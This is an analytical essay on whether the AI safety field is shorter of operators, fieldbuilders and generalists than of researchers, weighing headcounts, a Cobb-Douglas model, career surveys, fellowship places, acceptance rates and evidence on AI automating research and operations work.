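# Which roles AI safety lacks: the case that operators, fieldbuilders and generalists are scarcer than researchers

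## The jobs in question and what it means for a role to be scarce

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, policy work, teaching, journalism and grantmaking. In 2017 only a few dozen people did this full time, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. By 2025 the number had passed a thousand. Most of the field's training programmes prepare people for research. Since 2024, though, a growing number of those who run its organisations have argued that the field is shorter of people who can manage, hire, organise and found organisations than of people who can do research. Whether they are right depends partly on which jobs they have in mind and what they mean by "short".

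AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR study and test AI systems, and policy groups such as GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, advise governments and industry. The British government has an AI Security Institute, and the US government has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The nonprofits rely largely on philanthropy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of the previous three years' writing on hiring in the field, estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of that money. Training organisations bring in newcomers. BlueDot Impact teaches courses, Kairos supports university groups, and MATS runs a research fellowship, a paid placement of a few months that trains people and gives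 employers a record to judge them by.

### What the jobs involve

In this debate, a generalist manages projects, people or organisations across many functions rather than doing research. An operator is a generalist who keeps an organisation working. Zurek describes operations as work that someone has to do, which includes managing contracts, answering the shared mailbox and making sure salaries arrive on time.

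A head of operations, or chief operating officer, decides how all of that should run. 80,000 Hours compares the job to that of a strategy consultant who stays on to carry out the advice. The person in this role spends the week on management structures, hiring processes and the organisation's larger decisions, and in a small team may also run an event. A typical task is deciding how the organisation sets salaries, which affects everyone it later tries to recruit or keep.

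A chief of staff works for one leader and tries to free that leader's time. The OpenAI Foundation's *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience*, a job advert from summer 2026, lists routine work such as weekly updates, meeting agendas and decision logs. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, an advert from the same summer, includes specific projects such as running the search for a head of US policy from first contact to onboarding, and making sure the group gets a Washington office. The hire also takes on work that no one else is responsible for. The salaries suggest that these are not clerical posts, since GovAI offered between $148,000 and $205,000, and the OpenAI Foundation between $244,000 and $336,000.

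Programme managers run time-limited projects such as fellowships, workshops and conferences. At MATS, their weekly work changes with the phase of the programme. The work described in MATS's *Program Manager* advert includes leading applications and selection, building the assessment used to sort applicants, coordinating mentors and reviewers, and analysing how past cohorts fared.

Of these roles, the research manager works most closely with the research but does not set its agenda. MATS's *Research Manager* describes days spent talking to fellows and their mentors, commenting on papers, and making sure each project has a workable plan for getting to where it should be. Drawing up that plan with a fellow is typical of the job, which requires some knowledge of the science, though less than the researchers have. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

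Fieldbuilders bring people, money or coordination into AI safety. A fieldbuilder might write a course curriculum and teach it in an online seminar, or spend the week matching students with mentors. The daily work looks much like operations, but Zurek argues that it calls for more strategy, because someone who recruits and trains newcomers has to know what kinds of people the field will need.

Grantmakers decide which projects get money. Much of the work is reading proposals, understanding their plans and finding mistakes in them before the funder pays. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

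A founder starts an organisation that people in the other roles might work for. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes for the field, suggest a short fellowship for skilled communicators as one possible project. Its founder would have to draft a curriculum, find mentors, secure funding and prepare a first cohort. They would be doing programme management, fieldbuilding and fundraising at once, with nobody yet to delegate to.

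### Hard ops, soft ops and the trouble with "generalist"

People in the field divide operations into hard ops and soft ops. Hard ops are specialist functions such as finance, law and human resources. Soft ops are programme management, talent management and general management. The division determines where an employer can look for staff. Kairos and Constellation hold that an experienced accountant or lawyer who knows nothing about AI safety can usually do a hard-ops job well. For soft ops they also want mission alignment and context. Mission alignment is a commitment to reducing the risks that the organisation exists to reduce. Context is a working knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and disagreements, which lets someone spot an opportunity that an outsider would miss.

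80,000 Hours reports that even in small teams, chief operating officers almost always delegate payroll and taxes to staff or outside consultants. So the claimed shortage is mainly one of soft ops, and an organisation that cannot find an accountant has an ordinary hiring problem. But which operations jobs require familiarity with the field depends on the organisation's size. Zurek writes that nearly all of them do in a small organisation, while a larger one can hire finance staff without it.

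A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where much of this debate takes place, objected that the word "generalist" groups all non-technical roles together when each is its own specialism. The objection seems right. A skilled recruiter cannot simply take over a grantmaker's job, so a shortage of one need not mean a shortage of the other.

The people who make the case for generalists also categorize roles inconsistently. Kairos and Constellation begin their post by counting founders and chiefs of staff as generalists, but later list generalists, founders and chiefs of staff as separate hard-to-fill categories, alongside communications professionals and senior operators with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours puts both research management and grantmaking under fieldbuilding. Because the categories vary this much, a claim about "generalists" is of little use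 unless it specifies the job and level of seniority.

### How many people do this work

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation estimated that AI safety had "a few thousand" researchers and "a few hundred" people in other roles, a ratio of something like ten to one. They gave no method for the estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' figure of just over a thousand people in total for 2025.

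The 2025 count behind that lower figure added up the staff of named organisations and found about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. These categories do not separate researchers from everyone else. The non-technical half consists largely of policy, governance and advocacy groups, many of whose staff are researchers, while the technical half includes the staff of MATS and Constellation. The count also leaves out people who study AI safety at universities and companies that do not present themselves as safety organisations. That omission and a year of growth could explain some of the gap between one thousand and several thousand.

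Safety staff at the AI companies are the hardest to count. The companies declined to give figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), so Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count them using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The full column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic.

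Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and even people who find software bugs for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the total too low, though none of them offered a better one. The 2025 count had included only 40 people at Anthropic. Hiring may explain part of the gap between the two counts, but they also used different definitions of "safety", and neither separated the companies' safety researchers from the people who manage and support them.

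A better count may be coming. In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every AI safety organisation and establish its headcount and annual spending, and it is expected to publish the results. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describe some of the difficulties. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, and so could be counted four times. Contractors tend to be left out, as this one was. Some organisations work on AI only part of the time, such as Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers that devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk. Zurek, who looked for a reliable 2026 headcount in the same months, listed one among the things that somebody should publish.

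For now, the safest estimate is that the field has at least a thousand people, quite possibly several thousand, and that researchers far outnumber everyone else. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess by well-placed people. Even if accurate, it does not establish a shortage, because a research group of thirty may need only one head of operations. Nobody has worked out what the right ratio would be.

### Four meanings of "scarce"

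Calling a role scarce can mean that few people apply, that few applicants are good enough, that posts stay open for a long time, or that one more person in the role would add a great deal. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The number of applicants is the easiest sign of scarcity to observe, but reports of it conflict. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates are interested. Kairos and Constellation describe non-research posts that draw hundreds of applications. Both accounts could be true if the employers would never consider most of those applicants.

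Kairos and Constellation report that a typical soft-ops role attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom often between zero and five meet the core requirements of mission alignment, context and general competence, whereas a research post attracts dozens of qualified people. On this account, the shortage is of qualified applicants, not of applicants overall. The figures come from the two organisations' own experience and from anecdotes in their networks. Both organisations published the figures while announcing a new training programme for generalists, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The measure also depends on where employers set the bar. An employer who demands more context than the job needs will find fewer qualified people, even if the supply of candidates is unchanged.

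Long vacancies seem like firmer evidence of scarcity than judgements of quality because dates are harder to dispute, but a vacancy can close while the organisation still lacks a suitable manager. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader. Zurek also notes that such a search can end with a researcher stepping into management out of duty, though it does not suit them, which hides the problem from outsiders.

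Funders and people choosing a career most need to know how much one more person in a role would add. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input of which one more unit would raise output most. Applicant numbers and vacancy lengths cannot measure this, because a post can be hard to fill and make little difference once filled. An employer can also badly need a role and still find someone to do it. In *Chief of Staff* (2026), an advert posted in May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, called the staff work that turns its president's intentions into finished projects "an emerging bottleneck". Its careers site also lists a chief of staff post as filled, though that search may have taken a long time.

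A scarcer role is not necessarily a more important one. A field with no researchers would have no research for its operators to support, however hard operators were to find. Kairos and Constellation seem to have this in mind when they decline to make a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. But they also call generalists the binding constraint, which is a claim about the impact of the next person to join. Difficulty in hiring generalists is only part of the evidence that claim needs. Research has shortages too. In interviews that MATS held in late 2025, the people who hire and fund researchers complained most about a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones.

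The claim spread in about two years. In a 2024 survey, leaders in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field grew, ranked leadership and strategy first among skills to recruit for. Ryan Kidd of MATS made the case for founders in late 2025. By the end of spring 2026, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, Kairos and Constellation, 80,000 Hours, and Zurek had all written about the shortage.

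## The theoretical case that one more organiser adds more than one more researcher

The case for adding an organiser rather than a researcher rests on the economics of complementary inputs. Researchers get more done when someone competent runs their organisation, and someone who runs organisations achieves little without researchers to support. When two kinds of worker depend on each other like this, a field gains most by adding the kind it has too few of for the work at hand. Even if researchers outnumber everyone else in AI safety by ten to one, that ratio doesn't show on its own that the next person to join should be an operator or a fieldbuilder, because it is hard to know how many of each the work requires.

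Economists often describe output with a formula called the Cobb-Douglas production function. For AI safety it would be

Y = R^a × G^b

where Y is the field's output, R is the number of researchers and G is the number of generalists. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output depends on each group. If a is 0.8, then one per cent more researchers raises output by about 0.8 per cent. One more generalist adds bY/G to output and one more researcher adds aY/R, so the value of the generalist relative to the researcher is

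(b/a) × (R/G)

Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 3,000 researchers and 300 generalists. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, one more generalist is worth 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 researchers. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, one more generalist is worth only about half a researcher. One more of either adds the same amount when a is about 0.91 and b is about 0.09. A field of 3,300 people would produce the most with 660 generalists under the first pair of exponents and with 165 under the second. We therefore can't tell from headcounts alone whether the field would gain more from another generalist or another researcher.

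Nobody has measured those exponents for AI safety. In a commercial industry, economists can estimate them from each group's share of total wages, assuming that employers pay people roughly what they add. That assumption is weak for nonprofits that sell nothing and get most of their money from one funder.

The formula also assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing generalists. Suppose instead that each generalist can support ten researchers, and that no researcher can work without support. With 3,000 researchers, the 300th generalist would put ten idle people to work, and the 301st would add nothing. Real organisations probably fall between these two models, since researchers can do their own administration, but they do it badly and it takes time from their research.

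### A single organisation

The argument is easier to check inside one research group. Suppose 12 researchers each spend 15% of their time on administration, the equivalent of 1.8 full-time researchers. An operator who takes over two thirds of that work frees the equivalent of 1.2 researchers. A thirteenth researcher would add only 0.85, after also spending 15% of their time on administration. On these invented but not outlandish numbers, the group should hire the operator.

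The result depends on the group's size. In the example, an operator gives each researcher back a tenth of their time, so in a group of eight the operator frees the equivalent of 0.8 of a researcher, and hiring another researcher is slightly better. A second operator in the group of 12 could recover at most the remaining 0.6. The argument therefore supports hiring a first operator once the group is large enough, but gives little support to hiring operators in general. The people MATS interviewed reported that the need for managers rises as an organisation nears 20 staff, which fits this pattern.

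Counting hours leaves out much of what a good operator does. A head of operations might design a hiring process that finds a much better thirteenth researcher, or a research manager might persuade a fellow to drop a failing project in its second week. But operators can also create work for researchers through meetings, forms and approvals.

### The multiplier argument

Neither calculation explains why a capable researcher should leave research to run a course or a conference. The best-known argument for doing so is in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). If someone spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work, meaning research or policy, for the rest of the friend's career, instead of spending that time on direct work themselves, they add almost a whole career and nearly double their lifetime impact. 80,000 Hours suggests more loosely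 that an hour of fieldbuilding may enable many hours of direct work.

Bergal says the argument depends on how good the forgone direct work would have been and how easily one can persuade people of similar talent. A third factor, what the recruit would have done otherwise, matters about as much.

Suppose a researcher gives up a year of research to recruit someone who needs a year to become useful and then does work half as valuable as the recruiter's. If the recruit would never have joined otherwise and stays for 20 years, the field gains the equivalent of nine and a half years of the recruiter's research. A recruiter who found one such person per decade would roughly break even. But if the recruit would have joined anyway six months later, the gain is a quarter of a year, and the recruiter needs four such people every year to break even.

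Both kinds of recruit appear in the stories Bergal collected. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that she took AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because there were people around her at Oxford who already thought about it. She added that this led to a summer fellowship, so even a short acceleration may have had further effects. Bergal says the stories are partly cherry-picked, so they show that recruitment sometimes changes a career a great deal, but not how often.

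Bergal relies on judgement to estimate the value of the forgone work, and admits to having no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity-building. Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at larger organisations, including Redwood Research, METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams, could found a capacity-building organisation or help set its strategy early on, and would have more impact by doing so. A large research group loses little if it can fill a marginal hire's place with someone nearly as good, but the claim is much weaker for a researcher whom nobody could replace.

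Bergal also has a stake in the conclusion. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal joined in 2021, split between technical and capacity-building grants, and then moved to capacity-building full time after judging that team to be several times, perhaps ten times, more impactful. Bergal now thinks technical grantmaking opportunities look much better than they did then.

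The two Redwood Research leaders whom Bergal consulted gave qualified support. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, did not know how many of the marginal hires could do this work, but said that those who could should strongly consider it. He found it very unclear whether Redwood had produced more by doing research than MATS had by training researchers, and called MATS "at the very least competitive". Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, thought that people doing direct work should spend more of their time on capacity-building. This would not require them to leave research, and may be better than leaving if newcomers are drawn to people with research to talk about.

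The multiplier argument applies to fieldbuilders and to the founders of fieldbuilding organisations. It doesn't apply to a chief of staff at a policy group, for whom the case depends on the argument from complementary inputs. The two arguments can conflict. A fieldbuilder who recruits ten researchers and no operators raises R without raising G, which makes the shortage of operators worse. In the discussion under Bergal's post, one commenter said that much capacity-building effort was now going towards operations staff, generalists, middle managers and recruiters. If so, that would reduce the conflict.

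### Can anyone reliably change careers?

Most of Bergal's evidence is about persuasion. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people about what had influenced their careers. Many respondents worked on AI risk, but the surveys also covered other catastrophic risks and effective altruism.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 2020 survey, which was meant to inform the funder's own grantmaking. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Most of those invited were people whom the funder or its advisers expected to have unusually valuable careers. Before the survey, Rose and a colleague had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the impact of the rest. The answers suggested that impact was spread much more evenly. If that is right, a fieldbuilder can be useful without running one of the two or three best programmes.

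In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%) and the effective altruism conferences with 38 (12%).

These numbers are large for an open question, which people could have answered with "my partner" or "curiosity". They make it hard to believe that careers are too chaotic to influence on purpose. Using them to estimate the multiplier is much harder, for several reasons.

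The respondents were people who had stayed in this work. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories", with very little on people who started towards this work and turned away. The 2023 table has the same gap. It counts 82 people who credited a university group, but not the students who attended those groups and left unmoved or put off, or the hours the organisers spent. Estimating the multiplier requires both missing figures.

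The way the funder found its respondents probably raised the 60% figure. Bergal notes that the 2023 sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through organisations that do capacity-building, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's grantees in mind. The funder also supported a large share of the existing programmes, so anyone who named a programme was likely to name a funded one. It was also evaluating its own grants. That does not make the numbers wrong, and Bergal is frank about the problems, but an outside evaluator might have looked harder for people the programmes had failed to help.

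A programme can also be an important influence on someone's career without being necessary to it. Julian Hazell, then working on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a GovAI fellowship had been very important, but that Hazell would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless. That answer counts fully towards the programmes in a survey, but in the multiplier calculation it counts only for however many months they saved.

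Much of the credit for drawing newcomers in goes to people who were not organisers. The writings of six writers (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander) received 101 mentions between them in 2023, more than the university groups did. Several of the six are researchers whose books and essays were their direct work. On one measure in the 2020 survey, organisations got about 40% of the credit and conversations with specific people about 30%. Some of what draws newcomers in is therefore a by-product of research, and counting it as a benefit of fieldbuilding alone exaggerates fieldbuilding's advantage over research.

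The results are also old. Bergal says that the 2023 answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, and warns against treating them as current. For example, only six respondents named MATS, now one of the team's largest grantees. The surveys are decent evidence that programmes and writing changed careers in those years, but not that a year of organising adds more than a year of research.

### Recruits who drift to easier problems

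Even a programme that reliably produces researchers may produce little of value if they work on the wrong things. John Wentworth, a researcher who has mentored at MATS, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this had already happened in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can make progress and neglect harder ones that might decide whether humanity survives. If he is right, the number of recruits greatly overstates what recruitment achieves.

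Other researchers dispute the diagnosis, but if it is right, recruitment is worth less than it seems, and so is most of the research that a potential fieldbuilder gives up. A typical researcher who works on easier problems and recruits another person to do the same still doubles a small contribution. The objection matters most for the rare researcher who works on the hard problems. If a recruit's work is worth a tenth of that researcher's, then even a 20-year career that would not otherwise have happened adds the equivalent of only 1.9 years of the researcher's own work. A recruit who would have joined six months later anyway adds almost nothing. The objection is therefore a good reason for the field's most original researchers to stay in research, but not for the marginal hires whom Bergal has in mind.

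A commenter on Bergal's post replied differently, arguing that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The commenter thought most alignment work was useless, like most work in any field, and that helping people understand what is at stake with AI did more good. This argument supports fieldbuilding only if fieldbuilding recruits communicators and policy people as well as researchers.

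Recruits can also do harm, most obviously by joining teams that make AI more powerful. One commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a lower ratio from longer-term career data, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Some commenters also attributed the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to early efforts to build concern about AI risk, which could make the overall effect of fieldbuilding negative. Bergal replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the movement that worries about catastrophe, and that a world without that movement would probably face the same risks less prepared. Both claims seem very hard to test.

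### What happens when AI does the work

All of this assumes that people do the work. Kairos and Constellation consider it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, which would make generalists more valuable by comparison. But AI could also automate operations work first, since much of it consists of emails, schedules and spreadsheets.

In the production model, the effect of AI on a generalist's relative value depends on whether AI assists people or replaces them. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, output rises but the relative value of one more generalist does not change. If AI does the work of 3,000 additional researchers by itself, R effectively doubles, and so does the relative value of a generalist. AI that does the work of 300 generalists has the reverse effect.

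| Illustrative case (3,000 researchers, 300 generalists) | Value of one more generalist, in researchers, if a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 | The same if a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| AI doubles each researcher's productivity | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| AI does the work of 3,000 more researchers | 5 | 1.1 |
| AI does the work of 300 more generalists | 1.25 | 0.3 |

The best recent evidence on research comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People were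 still in charge, and most of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

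For late 2026, then, the second row of the table describes research better than the third, but this may not last. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

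The investigation was also about research that makes AI more capable, and safety research may differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. Some safety research is like that, such as running experiments on a model, but deciding which experiments are worth running is not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that the research tasks AI can complete inside those companies are much shorter than benchmarks imply.

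The most direct evidence on operations comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses. In spring 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop to open, which is recognisably an operator's job. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two people, but needed human help with the lease and permits. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then got one of the new employees to come in at the last minute. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

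Andon Labs tested some of those newer models at the end of November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* results, all 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and made 12 sales in total, 11 of them by Claude's businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing.

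This is weak evidence about operators, because most human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and programme managers don't have to find customers for a new product. Models do much better in a simulated year of running a vending machine business. On the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 4.7 with about $10,900. Agents can evidently keep a simple business in order for a long time when the suppliers and customers are simulated. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can run a research fellowship or manage an unhappy member of staff.

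AI is likely to take over the administrative parts of these jobs well before the others. If AI tools had already halved the administrative load in the group of 12 researchers, an operator who removed two thirds of the rest would free only 0.6 of a researcher, and the group would gain more by hiring a thirteenth researcher. That would weaken the argument that operators save researchers' time, but not the argument that they improve hiring and management. Roles that depend on judging people and winning their trust should stay scarce for longer, though Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that the founders were "quite sure" AI would be capable of managing.

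Automated research would strengthen the case for operators and managers but weaken the case for fieldbuilders who recruit researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter would therefore already put less effort into attracting beginners. In the earlier example, if human research stays useful for only three more years, a recruit who would not otherwise have joined adds one year of work instead of nine and a half. The recruiter then needs one such person every year just to make up for the year spent recruiting. Bergal accepts that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for school pupils, but replies that for everyone else the gap between getting involved and doing useful work is often less than a year, even for some university students.

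## Counts of training places, applicants and vacancies

The economic argument that generalists are scarce depends on how many the field trains and how many it needs. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, published in August 2025, Christopher Clay complained that almost all entry programmes were for researchers. Neav Topaz and co-authors published counts in April 2026 in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the post in which Kairos and Constellation made their case for generalists. The post lists 20 research fellowships, which its authors expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven fellowships for all other kinds of work, with about 300 places in total. They estimated that the few programmes open to fieldbuilders lead to only 5 to 10 generalist hires a year.

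### What the fellowship count covers

The research total is a forecast that Topaz and colleagues took from a separate analysis, which combined public and private information and extrapolated from data up to late 2024. They give no figures for individual programmes. For the other seven fellowships, they relied mainly on public numbers. Zurek's review gives the same range, with no sign of a separate calculation. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, attributes the range to Zurek, so all three mentions probably go back to one projection.

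One person can also fill more than one place. Topaz and colleagues describe the usual route into research as a series of programmes. Someone might do SPAR, a research programme for beginners, and then MATS, filling two of the 2,000 to 2,500 places. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The true overlap is probably larger, because people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

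Of the seven other fellowships, Tarbell trains journalists, the Frame Fellowship trains communicators, and Horizon and Talos prepare people for policy work in the United States and Europe. Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help founders, and Pathfinder supports university group organisers. None of them is mainly for future heads of operations, chiefs of staff or programme managers, so the figure of 300 places overstates how many operators the field trains. Even at Pathfinder, most fellows intend to become researchers. Astra, Constellation's own fellowship, had two people in its fieldbuilding track in the first half of 2026.

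The count of seven leaves out three incubators for founders and several services that help experienced professionals move into the field, all of which Zurek lists. It is also out of date, because Kairos and Constellation have since started a residency for 15 to 30 generalists, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced a new track for founders and fieldbuilders.

### Places per existing worker

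Research has about seven and a half times as many training places as all other roles combined, but it also has far more jobs. In the earlier illustrative field of 3,000 researchers and 300 others, the 2,250 research places (the middle of the range) come to 0.75 per existing researcher, while the 300 other places come to one per existing worker. By this measure, non-research roles are slightly better supplied with training places.

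Research has more training places per worker than other roles only if researchers outnumber everyone else by less than 7.5 to one. Kairos and Constellation guess that the ratio is about ten to one, which counts against their argument. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) supports it, with roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, which would give 3.75 research places per technical worker and 0.6 other places per non-technical worker. But those categories don't match the fellowships, since GovAI's fellows count as researchers in the tally of places and GovAI's staff count as non-technical in the headcount.

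Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show a shortage, because employers need people to replace those who leave and to fill new posts, and nobody has published either number by role. The estimate of 5 to 10 hires a year is more useful than the totals. If one in ten of 300 non-research staff left each year, employers would need 30 replacements a year just to stay the same size. But not all of those 30 would be fieldbuilders, and fellowships are not the main way into these jobs. Topaz and colleagues say people typically run a strong university group and then hope a fieldbuilding organisation will hire them directly.

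### Where fellows go afterwards

The imbalance in training places would matter little if enough research fellows went on to run things. Topaz and colleagues say that some do but that, anecdotally, this is rare. But if 1,800 of the 2,250 research fellows stayed in the field and even one in 50 took a generalist job, that would be 36 people a year, several times the output of the fieldbuilding programmes. If one in 200 did, it would be nine. No programme seems to have published the actual share.

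The programmes publish how many alumni stay in AI safety, in any role. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field and that 10% founded organisations. Clay also found about 80% across the nine fellowships, plus another 4.5% working at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This supports the MATS figure less than it seems to, because a third of Clay's 647 profiles belong to MATS fellows and everyone in the dataset had chosen to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay also had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and calls the result directional. Zurek thinks the true figure for all late-stage fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

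The share of fellows who go on to work in AI safety must be lower than four fifths for the field as a whole, if the projection of 2,250 places a year is anywhere near right. Four fifths would be 1,800 people a year, but the field grew by only about 230 a year between 2022 and 2025, from about 400 people to about 1,100. Even allowing for the people that count missed and for faster growth since, the field seems unlikely to have jobs for 1,800 newcomers a year. Many of the places must go to people who take more than one, are still studying, or then leave the field.

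Other programmes' claims are harder to assess. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos advertises that 70% of its alumni have (58 of 83), but neither has published an impact report. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the term.

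MATS, which publishes more data than most, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Depending on the cohort, 83 to 100% of respondents were at AI safety organisations (MATS, 2026), although the accompanying summary gives a lower range of 50 to 80% or more. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

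Thomas-Walters argues that placing a fellow who would not otherwise have found such a job enlarges the field only if the employer could not have hired someone equally good. If dozens of qualified people apply for each research post, as Topaz and colleagues report, placing one more junior researcher may mostly change who gets the job. Placing a generalist, such as a programme manager, would add more if the employer had no other acceptable candidate. Testing this would require asking employers about their second choices, and none of the 17 programmes has published such information.

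### Applicants and acceptance rates

Research fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies. Zurek's research, unpublished when the review appeared, found acceptance rates below 3% at many of them. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, Pivotal reports an acceptance rate of about 3%, and 1 to 5% for similar programmes. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a calculator for prospective applicants, describes rates under 5% as very common.

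MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. The first screen removed a tenth of applicants. In the second stage, a language model scored applications against set criteria, which left 804 applicants. Mentors then tested or interviewed 519 people and ranked 189 of them as candidates they might take.

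These rates overstate how far would-be researchers outnumber training places, because applicants usually try several programmes, and someone who applies to six and joins one adds five rejections to the total. Zurek also found that many research fellowships, and at least a few policy and governance programmes, accept fewer people than they have room for. This resembles the complaint about operations jobs, that employers turn away hundreds of people and still can't fill the post.

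Topaz and colleagues report that hiring rounds for non-research posts often had zero to five qualified people among hundreds of applicants. These rounds were mainly at fieldbuilding, technical and policy nonprofits that wanted more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. Topaz and colleagues don't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission to disclose how recent hiring rounds went.

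This restriction leaves out employers with a lower bar. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several leaders thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough context for jobs outside technical research. The zero-to-five figure is therefore evidence about posts that demand a lot of context, not the pass rate for operations jobs in general.

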